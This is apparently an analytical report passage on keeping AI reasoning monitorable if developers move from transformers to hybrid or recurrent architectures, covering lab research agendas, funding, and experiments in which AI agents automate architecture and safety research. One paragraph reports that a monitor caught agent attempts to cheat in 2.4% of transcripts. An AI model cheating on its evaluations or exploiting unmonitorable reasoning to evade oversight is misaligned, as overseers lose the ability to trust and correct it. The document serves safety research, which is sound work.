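OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model is below the limit, but outsiders can't check this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* would help, since it asks developers to disclose the relevant specifications of their base architecture along with its measures of monitorability.

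### What research agendas say

Redwood Research comes closest to naming an explicit architecture trigger. Besides regular reviews of monitorability, it proposes an outside review whenever a new architecture or training method gives a near-frontier model significantly greater opaque serial depth. It says a qualitatively new way of increasing depth could also justify one. By that standard, the reports about Astra's loops were reason enough for a review in September 2026. But the proposal covers only when to examine a model, not when researchers should change what they work on.

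Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the continuation of the current paradigm as a core assumption. If a new paradigm replaced it, many of the company's plans would no longer be appropriate and it would have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. A move away from the transformer might not count as such a change, because the paper defines the paradigm broadly, as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search, and finding more efficient algorithms. A model without attention layers could fit that definition. A model that reasons without writing out its steps could also fit, even though it would undermine some of the company's monitoring.

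The paper also argues that some problems are better left until more evidence is available, because safety measures are much easier to design once researchers know how a capability will arise. This fits the staged approach for architectures that exist only as ideas. It is a weaker argument for waiting on recurrent layers, which researchers can already download and study.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) gives a narrower condition. A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm. The roadmap concludes that such a case would work only if leading AIs kept looking like language models with readable reasoning. If they didn't, developers might train another model to translate the unreadable reasoning into text. The roadmap links to prediction markets on its assumptions, which a team could use to estimate p.

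Funders have shown interest in architecture without tying their money to signs of a shift away from the transformer. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) asks when methods that shape what a model learns work across architectures, sizes and training methods. Repeating key results on hybrids would help answer this. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which listed 21 research areas. One was designing more transparent architectures, though applicants in that area faced a higher bar than most. Another was developing small models that do more of their reasoning in natural language. Both areas aim to create better designs, and neither would fund adapting existing tools to designs that developers choose for other reasons.

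In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo recommend that outside researchers develop ways to monitor and control next-generation architectures in case efforts to preserve the current ones fail. They consider this work worthwhile however large the burden on developers of keeping their models monitorable. In the threshold model, this work has a low c.

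The model is also limited because it treats p, the probability of the shift, as fixed. Delaney and colleagues suggest agreements between companies, and government policies, that would discourage developers from giving up readable reasoning. If these worked, they would lower p. A team that studies chains of thought could help by measuring what would be lost without readable reasoning, so leaving the field at the first warning could make the shift more likely.

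### How automated research affects preparation time

AI systems that do research could shorten both the time a team needs to port its tools and the time developers need to change architectures. The threshold depends on the ratio of these two times. The next table keeps c = 1 and L = 4 and again assumes that each month of work prevents an equal share of the loss.

| Preparation needed | Warning | Loss prevented | Threshold |
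|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 5 months | 56% | 31% |
| 3 months | 5 months | 100% | 20% |
| 9 months | 2 months | 22% | 53% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 67% | 27% |

If automation speeds up only the porting, a team can redirect on weaker evidence. If it speeds up only the development of architectures, the team would need to be more than half sure of a shift, and redirecting by then could prevent less than a quarter of the loss. When both happen, as in the last row, the threshold is slightly below where it started. Automation might also reduce the resources needed to redirect, and halving c would lower the last threshold to 16%.

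Direct evidence shows that AI can design the layers used in hybrids. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported 105 new linear-attention designs from 1,773 automated experiments. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, May 2026), 11 agents had 24 hours to search for ways to combine basic layers. The agents tested models with millions of parameters, and the researchers scaled up the best designs. At a billion parameters, one of the transformer-Mamba hybrids improved accuracy by 3.8% over Llama 3.2.

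In an October 2026 experiment with stronger agents and harder baselines, Liu, An and colleagues gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering and dynamical systems (*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*). The agents could try 80 ideas for improving Gated DeltaNet-2, and 63 led to a trained and tested model. The best model, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector to the usual matrix state that contributes the same information to every query. When a new token arrives, the layer first corrects this vector and then stores the remaining error in the matrix.

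At 150 million parameters, the new design scored 29.8% on retrieval tests, compared with 25.8% for Gated DeltaNet-2. At 1.3 billion, it had the best average in every category, but its retrieval lead shrank to 0.4 points (67.3% against 66.9%). This is progress, though a flagship developer is unlikely to switch designs for the retrieval gain alone. Even a small improvement can create extra work for interpretability researchers. For example, an autoencoder whose entries each represent one write to a matrix has no entry for the new vector.

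Agents can search for architectures effectively because each candidate gets a score within a fixed budget. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of score matters. When they rewarded only text prediction, the search produced a design with weaker retrieval. None of the scores in these projects measured how easy a design was to interpret or monitor, so nothing in the search favoured designs that safety researchers could understand.

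Some safety work also has clear scores, and automation has done well on it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly improve a program, to search for probe designs that work in new situations. Adapting a probe to a hybrid model is a similar problem.

In April 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude look for ways to use a weak model to train a stronger one. At a cost of about $18,000, the copies recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23% for two human researchers. According to The Decoder, the result did not carry over to a production model.

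In August, Anthropic reported better results from a later experiment. Claude found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used in the search. Claude Sonnet 5 also tried more than 50 solutions on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, close to the released model's 72%. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 agent transcripts. These methods change a model's behaviour through training, so they are easier to score than an explanation of its internals. Anthropic tested them on models of different sizes but not on different architectures.

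Explanations are harder to automate because there is often no known right answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compared agents' findings on six published circuit analyses with those of human experts. The findings seemed to agree, but a closer look revealed deeper problems with the evaluation. A team could therefore receive a ported circuit analysis in days but need months to find out whether it is right.

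Agents also have trouble reproducing published work. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on reproducing results from 100 machine-learning papers. The best agent for each kind of task succeeded with 41% of papers when it had the code, data and trained model, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 15% when it had to write the code. The study used open-weight and mid-tier models, so the strongest agents of December 2026 would probably do better. Porting a tool to a new type of layer resembles the hardest of these tasks, because at least part of the code doesn't exist yet.

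The agents' most common mistake was to implement the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. For a hybrid, there may be no such numbers until someone has repeated the original experiments on it. Teams that repeat them early, and publish the results with code and test cases, would make later porting easier to automate and could wait longer before moving whole research programmes to hybrids.
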